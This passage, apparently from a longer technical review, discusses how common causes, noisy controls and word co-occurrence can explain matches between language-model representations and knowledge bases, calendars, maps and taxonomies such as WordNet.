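A shared trend can also produce a match between dissimilarity matrices. Suppose the items are 100 successive years, and the distance between two years is their difference in sea level in one matrix and in bread price in the other. If both quantities rise steadily, both distances grow with the number of years between the items, and the RSA score is close to 1. The match would still pass a permutation test, because shuffling the years destroys the trend and almost no shuffle scores as high. The same problem can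 arise with any items that have dates, such as wars or phone models. Whether the date counts as a cause makes little practical difference, because adjusting for the gap in years removes the match either way.

Defenders of the principle reply that yearly readings are not independent draws from a fixed distribution, so a correlation between them is not a correlation between probabilities. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this defence could also exclude the theatre troupe example from the principle, because an actor who is ill today is more likely to be ill tomorrow. The distances in a matrix are not independent draws either.

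Nancy Cartwright's objection involves an imaginary factory whose process makes a useful chemical with probability 0.8 and releases a pollutant whenever it does. Starting the process causes both but does not screen them off from each other, because they occur together with probability 0.8, whereas if they were independent given the start they would do so with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Clark Glymour objected that no such factory exists. However, something similar happens whenever a researcher conditions on a cause too far back in a causal chain. If a model and a knowledge base both reproduce a random mistake in an encyclopedia article, the article's text screens them off from each other, but the true facts do not.

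The principle also needs A and B to be distinct events. If one region of a dartboard lies inside another, hits on the two regions are correlated purely because of geometry. A similar overlap inflated Cowley and colleagues' score for water and temperature, because many of the differences they compared shared an endpoint. Quantum mechanics appears to violate the principle more seriously, but entangled particles have little in common with embeddings and knowledge bases.

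### From the world, the text or the knowledge base

A model and a knowledge base can match because the same world shaped both. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes how the world's structure gets into text. People encounter mountains and trails together, so they write about them together, and the words end up close together in a model trained on that text. The editors of a knowledge base live in the same world and record that trails run over mountains.

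A match can also arise because editors write the knowledge base from texts in the model's training data. A volunteer might read the Wikipedia article on Guizhou and record in Wikidata that Guiyang is the capital. A model trained on the same article learns the same thing. The article is the common cause, so the model and Wikidata will match even if the article is wrong.

If the knowledge base itself becomes training text, it can produce a match without a common cause. A simple program can turn the triple (Guiyang, capital of, Guizhou) into a sentence and publish it on a web page that then enters a model's training data. In studies of genes, the input text can contain the annotations that researchers later use as the reference. The influence could also run the other way if editors use a language model to fill gaps in the knowledge base.

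Finally, a property of the items can shape both spaces even when neither contains much information about how the items are related. Word frequency may have done this in the Wikidata study.

Several of these causes can operate at once, and adjusting for one leaves the correlation the others produce. If a model and a knowledge base match partly because of frequency and partly because of copied articles, controlling for frequency will still leave the match due to copying, which does not reflect independent knowledge of the facts.

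### Evidence of tracking and evidence of copying

A match can still be informative when it has a common cause. A barometer is useful because its readings correlate with storms, and they correlate because a drop in atmospheric pressure causes both. Similarly, a match between a model and a knowledge base is evidence that the model tracks the world if the state of the world caused the match, and evidence of copying if copied text caused it. If frequency caused it, the match shows that the model encodes frequency.

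Agreement between a model and a knowledge base is stronger evidence if their errors are independent than if the model copied the knowledge base. Suppose the knowledge base answers 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and the model answers 80% correctly, with independent errors. Both are right on 72% of the questions and both are wrong on 2%, so an answer they agree on is correct with probability 0.72/0.74, or about 97%. If the model had instead copied every answer from the knowledge base, the two would always agree, so their agreement would add no evidence and the probability would stay at 90%.

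The calculation for the independent model assumes that the two sources' errors are independent of each other, given the truth. Shared errors are therefore good evidence of copying. If a knowledge base and the model both put a town in the same wrong province, the world can't be the common cause of the mistake. Shared arbitrary decisions provide similar evidence. If a model consistently reproduces a taxonomy's choices in cases where the editors could reasonably have placed a species in either of two groups, it probably learned those choices from text that follows the taxonomy.

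### When controlling for the cause does not remove the match

Suppose a common cause has a correlation of 0.8 with a model's distances and 0.7 with a knowledge base's, and nothing else links the two. If the relationships are linear, the expected correlation between the model and the knowledge base is the product, 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Partial RSA subtracts this same product, so controlling for the cause gives a partial correlation of (0.56 − 0.56) / √((1 − 0.64)(1 − 0.49)) = 0.

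As with the noisy rival matrix in the previous section, this only works if the researcher can measure the cause accurately. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that comes from the quantity it is supposed to measure, with the remainder being noise. Sorjonen, Melin and Ingre (2020), in *Accounting for Expected Adjusted Effect*, give a formula that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman published in 1965 for a control with reliability ρ:

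partial correlation = (r − ρ R₁R₂) / √((1 − ρR₁²)(1 − ρR₂²))

Here r is the raw match, and R₁ and R₂ are the true cause's correlations with the two spaces. With a reliability of 0.5, the product subtracted from r falls from 0.56 to 0.28. The partial correlation is then 0.28 / √(0.68 × 0.755), or about 0.39, even though there is no direct link.

| Reliability of the measured cause | Partial correlation when the true value is 0 |
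|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.21 |
| 0.7 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.47 |

Even a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists usually consider acceptable, leaves more than a third of the original match in place.

When a common cause is measured with noise, controlling for it can leave a correlation that is mistaken for a direct link, and a larger sample makes this mistake more likely. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) simulated 120 summer days on which heat increased both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which correlated at 0.49. Controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4, lowered the correlation only to 0.33, while controlling for the recorded temperature lowered it to −0.02. When they repeated the simulation 10,000 times, the correlation was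 still statistically significant in 92% of runs after controlling for the ratings.

Westfall and Yarkoni also calculated how often a standard test would wrongly indicate an independent link. With the same reliability, the rate was 48% for 3,000 observations and weaker underlying correlations of 0.3, and 76% for 30,000 observations and correlations of only 0.2. More data, including more items in an RSA, makes the estimate more precise but does not remove its bias. Better measurements of the other two variables also increase the risk of a false positive, as Sorjonen and colleagues found, because they make the leftover correlation easier to detect.

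Comparisons with knowledge bases often have to rely on a noisy control. A researcher who suspects that co-occurrence caused a match would want to count how often words occur together in the model's training text. Many developers do not publish that text, so the researcher might use Wikipedia instead. Comparing counts from two halves of Wikipedia would show how much sampling noise they contain, but not how far Wikipedia differs from the training text, so it would overestimate the counts' reliability as a control.

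The reliability at which a control would fully explain the match is the product of its measured correlations with the two spaces, divided by the raw match. In the example with a reliability of 0.5, the measured correlations are about 0.57 and 0.49. Their product is about 0.28, and dividing that by the raw match of 0.56 gives 0.5. If the control's reliability could plausibly be that low, the 0.39 left after controlling for it is no evidence of a direct link. Sorjonen and colleagues recommend a similar check for regression coefficients, though their method handles only one control at a time.

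### Mediators and common effects

Even a perfectly measured control can mislead if it is a mediator, meaning a step through which one thing affects another. Suppose the real relatedness of animals correlates 0.9 with how often their names occur together in text, and this co-occurrence correlates 0.8 with the distances in a model that has no other source of information. The model's expected correlation with real relatedness is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and adjusting for co-occurrence reduces this to 0.72 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 0. The adjustment removes the effect being studied, because the model learned how animals are related through the text. A researcher who overlooked this might conclude that the model had learned only which words occur together.

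The partial correlation would also be 0 if the text had shaped both the model and the knowledge base, or if the knowledge base had shaped the text and the text had shaped the model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that if Y screens off X from Z, Y may be their common cause or may lie on a causal path between them, in either direction. The correlations alone can't distinguish these cases, so a researcher has to know something about how the knowledge base and the training text came about. Dates can help, since a fact that editors first added to the knowledge base in 2025 can't have reached a model from there in 2023.

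In the Reddit study, topic is a mediator if insomnia leads people to write about sleep and the model is given only what they write. If communities discuss sleep for unrelated reasons, and those discussions influenced which symptoms the annotators assigned, topic is a common cause and adjusting for it is appropriate.

Controlling for a common effect can create a correlation where none existed. Suppose a search engine ranks results using both a model's embeddings and a knowledge base, and its distances correlate 0.6 with each. If the model and the knowledge base are unrelated, their partial correlation after controlling for the search engine is (0 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or about −0.56. Economists call unsuitable adjustments "bad controls". *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) describes graphical tools for recognising them, which require the researcher to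 draw a diagram of the assumed causes before choosing what to adjust for.

### Removing the similarity of the inputs

When two networks process the same photographs, the photographs are a common cause of both geometries. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found that this shared input can make even random networks look alike. They made two random networks by adding noise to every parameter of a ResNet-18 image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On 20 CIFAR-10 images, the first layers of the random networks had a CKA of 0.99. The original network and a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.95, although they had far more in common.

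To correct for this, the researchers computed a table K₀ of similarities between the raw images. They then subtracted as much of it as possible from each network's own table K:

dK = K − αK₀

The coefficient α minimises the sum of the squared remaining entries. The RSA version applies the same subtraction to distances and computes the rank correlation between the two remainders, which is close to partial RSA. The CKA version also removes negative eigenvalues, because the subtraction can leave a table that no set of points could produce. After the correction, the random networks scored 0.43 and the related ones 0.72.

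In a larger test, Cui and colleagues compared the ImageNet network with 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and counted how many scored significantly higher than pairs of random networks. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, ordinary CKA identified either none or 28% of them, depending on how the researchers made the random networks, while corrected CKA identified all 50. From the fifth block on, neither version identified more than 4%. The researchers suggest that the deeper layers really differ, because the two datasets contain different classes. They also suggest that similarity between inputs may not simply add to the similarity that deep layers compute.

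The correction had mixed results elsewhere. When the researchers fine-tuned a multilingual language model on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian, they expected it to change more for languages less like English. The rank correlation between CKA and the languages' similarity to English was −0.36 without the correction and 0.92 with it, though from only four languages. The correction barely improved CKA as a predictor of how networks would perform on corrupted photographs, raising the rank correlation from 0.139 to 0.145.

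The method removes only what the chosen table K₀ captures. A photograph determines everything an image network computes from it, so holding the entire input fixed would leave nothing to compare. Subtracting pixel similarity removes less and is reasonable if the question is what a network adds to the pixels. Cui and colleagues compared networks with each other, not with a knowledge base. For a text-embedding model, the corresponding control would be the overlap in wording between items' descriptions. Whether to subtract it would depend on whether the wording carries the knowledge of interest.

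### Changing the training data and the task

Statistical adjustment requires guesses about causes, whereas in an experiment researchers can change a suspected cause and observe the effect. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks with the same architecture and varied how much of the training data or the task each pair shared. They used ten pairs for each image experiment and six for text.

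One experiment varied only the data, by training both networks on the same classes of image but letting them share anywhere from none to all of the individual photographs. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the fitted CKA rose from 0.45 with no shared photographs to 0.57 with identical sets. It rose from 0.49 to 0.61 on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and from 0.80 to 0.87 for small language models trained on Shakespeare. For variational autoencoders, which compress images and reconstruct them, it stayed at about 0.99 regardless of the overlap.

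Two CIFAR-100 networks trained on no photographs in common were almost four fifths as similar as two trained on identical data. Shared examples therefore account for only a small part of the similarity. Most of the rest could come from the common source of the photographs, but some could come from the shared architecture and some from chance, since CKA is above zero even for unrelated spaces.

Li and colleagues trained pairs of networks on identical images, each containing a coloured shape and a digit, and varied only the labels. When one network learned to name the shape and the other the digit, their tasks had nothing in common and the networks barely matched, with a fitted CKA of about 0.01. The fitted CKA rose to 0.33 when each network learned two properties, one of which they shared, and to 0.65 when both learned all three.

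However, the number of classes also rose from 8 or 10 to 800 as the overlap increased. Networks that distinguish 800 combinations might resemble each other more because they must preserve more of the image, whether or not they have the same task. A pair in which both networks learned only the shape would have separated the two explanations, but the experiment did not include one.

The researchers also increased the number of classes that the two networks shared, which increased their shared data too. CKA generally rose, but on CIFAR-100's test images it fell from 0.76 to 0.65. They nevertheless conclude that combining data and task overlap has the strongest effect, because it had the highest mutual information with CKA (0.747, against 0.566 for task and 0.360 for data). Mutual information measures how much knowing the overlap reduces uncertainty about the CKA score. It doesn't distinguish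 rises from falls, so the fall on CIFAR-100 can increase it just as a rise would. The three figures also come from different sets of models and images, which makes the ranking less convincing than the individual experiments.

These networks were small, and none of the experiments involved a knowledge base. A comparable experiment would train two language models on the same text, except that the second model's copy would omit every passage generated from Wikidata. If the second model matched Wikidata less closely than the first, the difference would show how much of the match depended on those passages.

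### Human senses and human culture

Ramidi and Scharp argue that a much broader common cause may explain why embeddings of text, images, sounds and brain activity often agree. People made all of the data. Ordinary photographs record only the wavelengths that human eyes detect, about 380 to 780 nanometres, usually from human eye level. Image compression discards details that people rarely notice, and audio formats suit the range of human hearing. Languages developed among people with the same kind of brain, living under the same gravity and atmosphere. Agreement across these kinds of data might therefore reflect human biology, culture and Earth's environment.

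They offer this as an alternative to the Platonic representation hypothesis, on which models converge on a shared statistical model of reality. They object, among other things, that the shared structure includes things that do not exist. The word "dragon" lies near "serpent" and "monster" in English embeddings, and its Portuguese equivalent lies near the equivalents of both. Pictures of dragons would presumably show the same pattern. This agreement comes from stories and pictures. A knowledge base that classifies dragons as legendary creatures could match a model for the same reason, and the match would be evidence that the model tracks a human tradition.

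The argument is weaker against matches about things that exist. Human senses select which parts of the world enter the data, but they do not invent them. A photograph that leaves out ultraviolet light is still evidence of where the trees were. On Ramidi and Scharp's account, patterns in the world cause patterns in human experience, which cause patterns in text and images. Human experience is then partly a mediator, so controlling for it would also remove the world's influence. Human experience is a rival explanation only for structure that people add, such as a boundary between two colours where there is no physical boundary.

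Ramidi and Scharp present no experiment that separates the two contributions, and every existing dataset comes from people on Earth. They suggest building a simulated world with a known structure, generating images, sounds and descriptions from it, and testing whether separately trained models recover that structure. They also propose comparing data from different cultures, and recordings from other primates. Comparing human languages would vary culture but not biology, so agreement among them could rule out the peculiarities of one culture as the explanation, but not those of human perception.

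## Taxonomies, maps and calendars recovered from word co-occurrence

According to Ramidi and Scharp, a model learns the world's structure from the co-occurrence of words in text. Co-occurrence is easy to count, so researchers can work out how much of a model's map, calendar or taxonomy the counts alone would produce.

### Maps, circles and hierarchies in language models

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of places, events and dated works through Llama-2, a family of Meta language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. At every layer, they recorded the activations at the last token (a word or piece of a word) of each name. They then trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude, or a date, from these activations. The places covered the world, the United States and New York City, according to *Automatic Mapping of Anatomical Landmarks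 from Free-Text Using Large Language Models* (2024), a similar study of 117 landmarks in the human body. Gurnee and Tegmark also compared the linear probes with nonlinear ones and concluded that the models represent location linearly. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reanalyses two of the datasets, which even after filtering contain 29,503 songs, books and films and 17,381 American places.

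Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as points on circles (*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, 2024).

WordNet's hierarchy also appears in the geometry. To explain this, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, start from the idea that a direction represents a concept if moving along it makes the model more likely to express that concept without affecting unrelated ones. Moving from "bird" to "fish" should change the kind of animal but not whether the thing is an animal. The step from the animal vector to the bird vector should therefore be at right angles to the animal vector.

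This explanation is functional because it derives the geometry from the operations that the geometry supports. The co-occurrence theory derives the same geometry from word counts, without assuming that anything uses the geometry.

### From counts of word pairs to positions

Let P_ij be the share of all nearby word pairs in a text that consist of words i and j, and let P_i be word i's overall share. If the two words occurred independently, P_ij would equal P_i × P_j. The normalised co-occurrence matrix M measures the departure from independence:

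M_ij = (P_ij − P_iP_j) / (½(P_ij + P_iP_j))

An entry of M is 0 when two words appear together as often as chance predicts, 1 when they do so three times as often, and −2 when they never do. When the rate is close to chance, M is nearly equal to the logarithm of P_ij / (P_iP_j), which linguists call pointwise mutual information. Because the formula adjusts for how frequent each word is, two common words do not get a high value just for being common. This removes the simplest form of the frequency problem in the Wikidata study.

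Word2vec (2013) learns word vectors from pairs of words that appear near each other. Earlier work by Karkada and others showed that it approximately minimises ‖WWᵀ − M‖², where each row of W is one word's vector. Training therefore moves the inner product of two words' vectors towards their entry in the matrix M. With 25,000 words and a few hundred dimensions, the match can't be exact, and the best approximation uses M's leading eigenvectors.

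An eigenvector of M assigns each word a value. Multiplying by M replaces each word's value with the sum of all the words' values, weighted by how strongly each co-occurs with that word. For an eigenvector, this multiplies every value by the same number, the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate of the embedding, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, so eigenvectors with large eigenvalues spread the words farthest apart.

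Suppose that M depends only on how far apart two items are in time, in space or in a tree, so that M_ij = C(d) for some function C of the distance d. If the embedding has enough dimensions to reproduce M, the squared distance between two vectors is

‖w_i − w_j‖² = 2(C(0) − C(d))

If C falls as d grows, the embedding distances have the same rank order as the distances in the knowledge base, and RSA with Spearman's coefficient gives a score of 1. A program that only counted word pairs would therefore get this score against the calendar, map or taxonomy.

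### The months as a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, use the term "translation symmetry" for this dependence on distance alone. For months, it means that January and March co-occur as strongly as June and August, relative to the words' frequencies.

To see why this produces a circle, we can number the months from 1 to 12 and give month m the value cos(30° × m), a wave that rises and falls once a year. The months d places before and after month m co-occur with it equally, and their values sum to 2cos(30° × d) × cos(30° × m), a multiple of month m's own value. This holds for every gap d, so multiplying the wave by M only rescales it. The matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue, and the two waves together place month m at an angle of 30° × m on a circle.

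Waves with two or more cycles a year are also eigenvectors, and C determines their eigenvalues. Suppose an entry of M is 1 for a month with itself and halves with each month of separation. The yearly pair of waves then has an eigenvalue of 1.98, the twice-yearly pair 0.98 and the next pair 0.61. (A constant pattern has the largest eigenvalue, 2.95, but centring removes it.) The first two principal components are therefore the yearly waves, and plotting them shows a circle. They account for only 44% of the variance, and the twice-yearly waves for another 22%. Adding a third component bends the circle into a saddle, and the real month vectors also have this shape.

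In this example, Spearman RSA between the embedding and the calendar is 1 and Pearson RSA is about 0.90. The Pearson score is lower because embedding distances level off as months get further apart. Squared distance is 1 for neighbouring months, 1.75 for months three apart and 1.97 for months six apart.

Karkada and colleagues tested the assumption on English Wikipedia, using 2.72 billion tokens and the 25,000 most frequent words. As assumed, the co-occurrence of two months depended mainly on the interval between them, and it fell roughly exponentially as the interval grew. The largest departure from this pattern was in the entries for a month with itself, but adding the same amount to all of those entries raises every eigenvalue equally and leaves the waves unchanged. The vectors they computed from M put the months in order around a circle, as did the activations of Gemma 2 2B, which was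 trained on far more than Wikipedia.

The circle consists of separate points, one per word, and a model need not place anything between them. When Karkada and colleagues treated phrases such as "January 1" as single words, all 365 dates lay along the predicted curve, so the text supports finer positions if there are words for them. Engels and colleagues report that the circles in their models reflect a continuous notion of time. However, *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) found little sign that ordinary text places weekdays in the gaps between those points. It takes web excerpts that end in a weekday, substitutes each of the other six, and subtracts the average of the seven versions to isolate the part of the context's effect that differs between weekdays. Context mostly shifted all seven together and did not systematically rotate them into positions between days.

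### Years, states and the success of linear probes

Historical years lie on a line with two ends. The leading components are still waves, but their frequencies are no longer whole numbers, and the plot of the first two is an open arch instead of a circle. Any two components plotted against each other should trace a Lissajous curve, a predictable looping shape. The Wikipedia vectors for the years 1700 to 2020 trace these curves, with some kinks.

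This also explains how a linear probe can recover a date when no coordinate of the embedding is a date. The probe adds up waves, and sine waves of increasing frequency can approximate a straight ramp from −1 to 1. The first wave accounts for 61% of the ramp's variance, the first three for 83% and the first ten for 94%. Karkada and colleagues derive a bound on the squared error of such decoding that falls as r^(−1/D), where r is the number of components the probe can use and D is the number of dimensions of the underlying space. Halving the bound takes about twice as many components for dates (D = 1) and four times as many for a map (D = 2).

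They tried this on the vectors for the years 1900 to 2020, training probes on 60 years and testing them on the rest. The training error fell at about the predicted rate. With plain regression, the test error peaked when there were as many components as training years, which is the usual result of overfitting. A penalty on large coefficients removed the peak. Counting word pairs therefore also produces vectors from which a probe can recover years, so Gurnee and Tegmark's result does not require Llama-2 to have learned a map by some special process.

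For geography, Karkada and colleagues built a matrix for the 48 contiguous American states in which co-occurrence fell exponentially with the distance between the states' centres. Because the states do not form a regular grid, the researchers computed the matrix's eigenvectors numerically. The leading eigenvectors varied slowly across the country. Similar patterns appeared in the Wikipedia vectors, in a text-embedding model and in Gemma 2 2B.

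The evidence for states is weaker than for months. The researchers chose the distance function's two parameters by eye, although they report that the patterns hardly depend on these values. They also left out Gemma's first component, which separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the others. They show the agreement mostly in plots, with no score or permutation null, and two smooth patterns on a map can look alike without matching closely.

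### Removing the co-occurrences of months

Karkada and colleagues found that the months still form a circle when the data on their co-occurrence with each other is removed, so the circle does not require text that mentions neighbouring months together. Their abstract describes removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but the experiment in their appendix is narrower. They set every month–month entry of M to 0, the value for independent words, left the rest of the matrix unchanged, and computed 1,000-dimensional vectors. They excluded May, and the other months still formed a circle in the right order, with inner products close to the removed co-occurrences.

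The difference between the two descriptions affects what the result rules out. Deleting the sentence "Snow covers the pass from December to February", for example, would also have removed one co-occurrence of "snow" with each month, whereas changing the matrix removes only the link between December and February. In a related test, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020) did delete every sentence containing both words of a related pair, and found that word vectors could still complete analogies such as "king is to queen as man is to woman".

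The circle survives because many other words vary with the season. "Ski" appears more with December than with August, and "beach" does the opposite. Karkada and colleagues describe this with a latent variable t, the time of year. Word i is most common at its own time t_i, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) × (1 + g(t − t_i))

where g is positive near the peak and negative far from it. They assume that once the time of year is fixed, words occur independently of one another. This is Reichenbach's screening off, with the season as the common cause. Averaging over the year then gives

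P(i, j) = P(i)P(j) × (1 + K(t_i − t_j))

where K depends only on the gap between the two words' peaks. Translation symmetry is now a consequence of the season's influence and no longer an assumption about months.

For example, if g is a cosine wave with amplitude 0.8, then K is a cosine wave with amplitude 0.8²/2 = 0.32. Two words co-occur 32% more often than chance if they peak on the same date, at the chance rate if they peak three months apart, and 32% less often than chance if they peak six months apart.

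The yearly wave's eigenvalue grows with the number of seasonal words. In this example it is about 0.16 per word, or 1.9 for the twelve months alone and 160 for a thousand seasonal words. Erasing the entries among the months removes a block that contributes about 1.9, just over 1% of the total, so the leading waves hardly change. An embedding with enough dimensions to reproduce every entry of M would also reproduce the zeros. The circle remains because the embedding has too few dimensions to reproduce those zeros and keeps only the patterns that many words share.

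Karkada and colleagues checked this by building small matrices from the twelve months and a few helper words, again with the month–month entries set to 0. Ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. The error fell in proportion to one over the square root of the number of helper words, and it fell faster for seasonal words than for random ones.

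The choice of helper words favoured this result, because the researchers scored words for seasonality using the known order of the months. The test with the full vocabulary had no such selection, so it is better evidence that calendar information is spread across the language.

### Seasons, spelling and wars

The word counts determine the geometry of vectors computed from M, so the world can affect it only through the text. Whether a match with a calendar is evidence that the vectors track the world depends on what produced the counts.

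In the experiment with the months, the circle survives without direct links between months. It therefore doesn't depend on text that states the conventional order, such as lists of months or phrases like "from March to April", and can also come from words about weather, sport and holidays. Snow in January is a fact about the northern winter, but "Christmas" carries seasonal information because of a human tradition. The experiment doesn't show how much each kind of word contributes.

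Cases where the text and the calendar disagree are more direct evidence that the text is the nearer cause of how the months are arranged. May is out of position in the Wikipedia vectors because "may" is also a verb. Gemma 2 2B shows the same distortion when the prompt is only the month's name, but the distortion fades from layer to layer when the prompt begins "The month of the year is".

The kinks in the curve of the years fall at the two world wars. Wikipedia has far more articles about the wars than about quieter periods, which disturbs the symmetry between equally long years. The kinks are therefore due partly to the wars themselves and partly to what people choose to write about. In Gemma, years with the same final digits, such as 1735, 1835 and 1935, also have similar activations, but this is because the model reads numbers one digit at a time, not because of history or the text's subject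 matter.

These departures from the correct calendar are useful in the same way as the shared errors that distinguish copying from independent knowledge. Comparing a model only with the correct calendar shows that the match is imperfect, while also comparing it with the co-occurrence matrix can show where the imperfections came from.

### A tree of seven organisms

Distance in a taxonomy can shape the geometry in the same way as distance in time. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) starts from the observation that words closer together in WordNet tend to co-occur more. It illustrates the theory with a seven-word tree. "Organism" is at the top, "plant" and "animal" are below it, "flower" and "tree" are below "plant", and "bird" and "fish" are below "animal".

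Across WordNet as a whole, they found that average co-occurrence falls with the number of steps d between two words roughly as

f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

The values are 1.97 for a word with itself, 0.57 at one step, 0.17 at two, 0.05 at three and 0.01 at four.

One pattern gives "bird" the value +1, "fish" −1 and every other word 0. The weighted sum for "bird" is 1.97 − 0.17 = 1.80, and for "fish" it is −1.80. Every other word is equally far from both, so the contributions from "bird" and "fish" cancel and its sum is 0. The sums equal the original pattern multiplied by 1.80, so the pattern is an eigenvector.

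A contrast between plant words and animal words has a larger eigenvalue because more words reinforce it. For "flower", the contributions are now 1.97 from itself, 0.57 from "plant" and 0.17 from "tree", minus only about 0.08 from the three animal words. The exact pattern gives slightly different weights to general and specific words. The five largest eigenvalues are as follows.

| Pattern | Eigenvalue |
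|---|---|
| All seven words have the same sign | 3.47 |
| Plant, flower and tree against animal, bird and fish | 2.71 |
| Bird against fish | 1.80 |
| Flower against tree | 1.80 |
| General words against specific ones | 1.73 |

The embedding first captures the pattern common to all the words, then separates plants from animals, and then separates birds from fish and flowers from trees. An embedding with few dimensions keeps the broad division and loses the finer ones. Nava and Wyart prove that broad splits come before finer ones on any balanced tree if co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance in the tree. Branches of WordNet are irregular, so the proof applies to them only approximately.

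The pattern that separates birds from fish has the same eigenvalue as the pattern that separates flowers from trees, so any linear combination of the two is also an eigenvector. The theory therefore allows a component that separates birds and flowers from fish and trees, even though it would look like a failure to learn the taxonomy. For this reason, Nava and Wyart compare predicted and observed components in groups, not one by one.

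### WordNet in word2vec and Gemma

To test the theory beyond one hand-picked tree, Nava and Wyart matched 11,735 WordNet concepts with single words, choosing words with one dominant meaning where they could. They then sampled balanced trees of 15 words, up to 5,000 for each of 21 starting concepts. For each tree, they measured what share of the first k predicted patterns lies in the space spanned by the first k observed patterns. This share is 1 for a perfect match and k/15 on average for random directions.

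The word2vec-style vectors and the output vectors of Gemma 2B, which the model uses to score possible next words, both fit the theory much better than shuffled versions did. Nava and Wyart report the fit as curves rather than a single figure, so the match is clearly better than chance, but it is less clear how much of the geometry the theory explains. The real vectors also fit better than a stricter null that keeps the same 15 vectors in each tree and shuffles only their positions, so having 15 related words in the sample is not enough to produce the match. Smaller trees of seven words allowed 144 starting concepts, and the result held for most of them.

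Nava and Wyart computed the word2vec-style vectors from the same kind of matrix that supplied f(d), so a match there mainly shows that distance in WordNet describes co-occurrence well enough within individual trees, where pairs at the same distance can differ widely. Gemma's vectors provide a more independent test, because the theory does not describe how such a model trains. In the middle layers of Gemma and of a small Llama model, the alignment was above chance but much weaker than in the output vectors. Nava and Wyart prompted both models with a single word and used one layer without searching for a better one, so other prompts or layers might align better.

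Nava and Wyart also repeated Park and colleagues' orthogonality test on vectors built only from f(d). The vector from a parent concept to its child was nearly orthogonal to the parent's vector, as in Gemma. This was not the case when parents were chosen at random.

A simplified version works on the seven-word tree. Here "animal" is represented by the average of the vectors for animal, bird and fish, and "bird" by its own vector. The cosine between the step from animal to bird and the animal vector is −0.04, so the two are nearly perpendicular. When "plant" is used as the wrong parent, the cosine is −0.56.

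Part of this near-zero value comes from averaging. The differences between a set's members and their average cancel out, so even three unrelated vectors of equal length at right angles to one another would give a cosine of exactly 0. The full test reduces this effect by drawing a separate random 70% of the descendants for each concept, and the cosine for vectors shuffled across the whole vocabulary then moves away from zero. Right angles are still weak evidence of a hierarchy, because concept vectors in the simulations of *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) tended to become nearly orthogonal whether or not the concepts depended on one another.

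The co-occurrence result shows that vectors with no function also pass the orthogonality test, so passing it no longer supports the functional explanation. Nava and Wyart note that a geometry that arises from word counts could still be useful to the model, so the functional explanation may yet be true.

It is less clear what a match with WordNet implies about the world than it was for months, because Nava and Wyart did not remove the direct co-occurrences of parent and child words. Sentences such as "an owl is a bird", which are common in encyclopedias, may contribute a good deal to the match, in which case the taxonomy would be stated outright in the text. Words could also share contexts because the things themselves are alike, as when birds and fish both eat, breed and migrate. Setting the co-occurrence entries between related words to 0, as Karkada and colleagues did for months, would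 help to distinguish these explanations.

The answer probably also differs between branches. The same structure appears in trees that start from "cognition". Resemblance among organisms has a basis in biology, but the categories of mental life depend more on how people choose to classify it.

### Agreement that static word vectors do not share

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) argue in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* that what language models have in common can't be reduced to co-occurrence, which seems to contradict the co-occurrence theory. They tested 23 models from six families, with 0.4 to 32 billion parameters, on about 300 words. They put each word into six short templates, such as "Thinking of the sensory and perceptual properties of [word]". They then compared the arrangement of the words in pairs of models, using a version of CKA that corrects for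 small samples.

At matching depths, most pairs of models scored above 0.7. Models given real context agreed more than in any of three comparisons: between models given templates with scrambled words, between language models and word2vec vectors, and between language models and GloVe vectors. Word2vec and GloVe are static, meaning that each word has one vector whatever the context. The gap between real and scrambled context widened in deeper layers. The effect size was at least 0.82 on a scale where 0 means no difference, so a randomly chosen score with real context was higher than a randomly chosen comparison score at least 91% of the time.

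The p-values below 0.0001 are less informative because the scores are not independent. Many of them share the same models and words. The difference is still large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The cause of the lower agreement with static vectors is harder to establish. Two modern language models have similar architectures and were trained on much of the same text, while the word2vec vectors were trained on Google News. The lower agreement might therefore reflect a different corpus or a cruder method, even if co-occurrence shaped all of the spaces. Hu and colleagues do not report how well word2vec and GloVe agree with each other, which would have given some idea of the highest agreement to expect. Static vectors trained on the same text as one of the language models would allow a fairer comparison.

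Scrambling the template is a better control because the models, the text they learned from and the target words all stay the same. The drop in agreement shows that part of the shared geometry depends on the phrase being coherent. But scrambled phrases are also unlike anything in the training text, and models may differ more from one another on unfamiliar input.

The finding is consistent with the theory. Suppose that every language model's kernel is the sum of two unrelated parts of equal size, one from pairwise co-occurrence and the other from context. If all the models share both parts, their CKA with one another is 1, while their CKA with static vectors that contain only the co-occurrence part is 1/√2, or 0.71. The higher agreement between language models shows that the context part exists, but the co-occurrence part could still be present and responsible for the calendar and the map.

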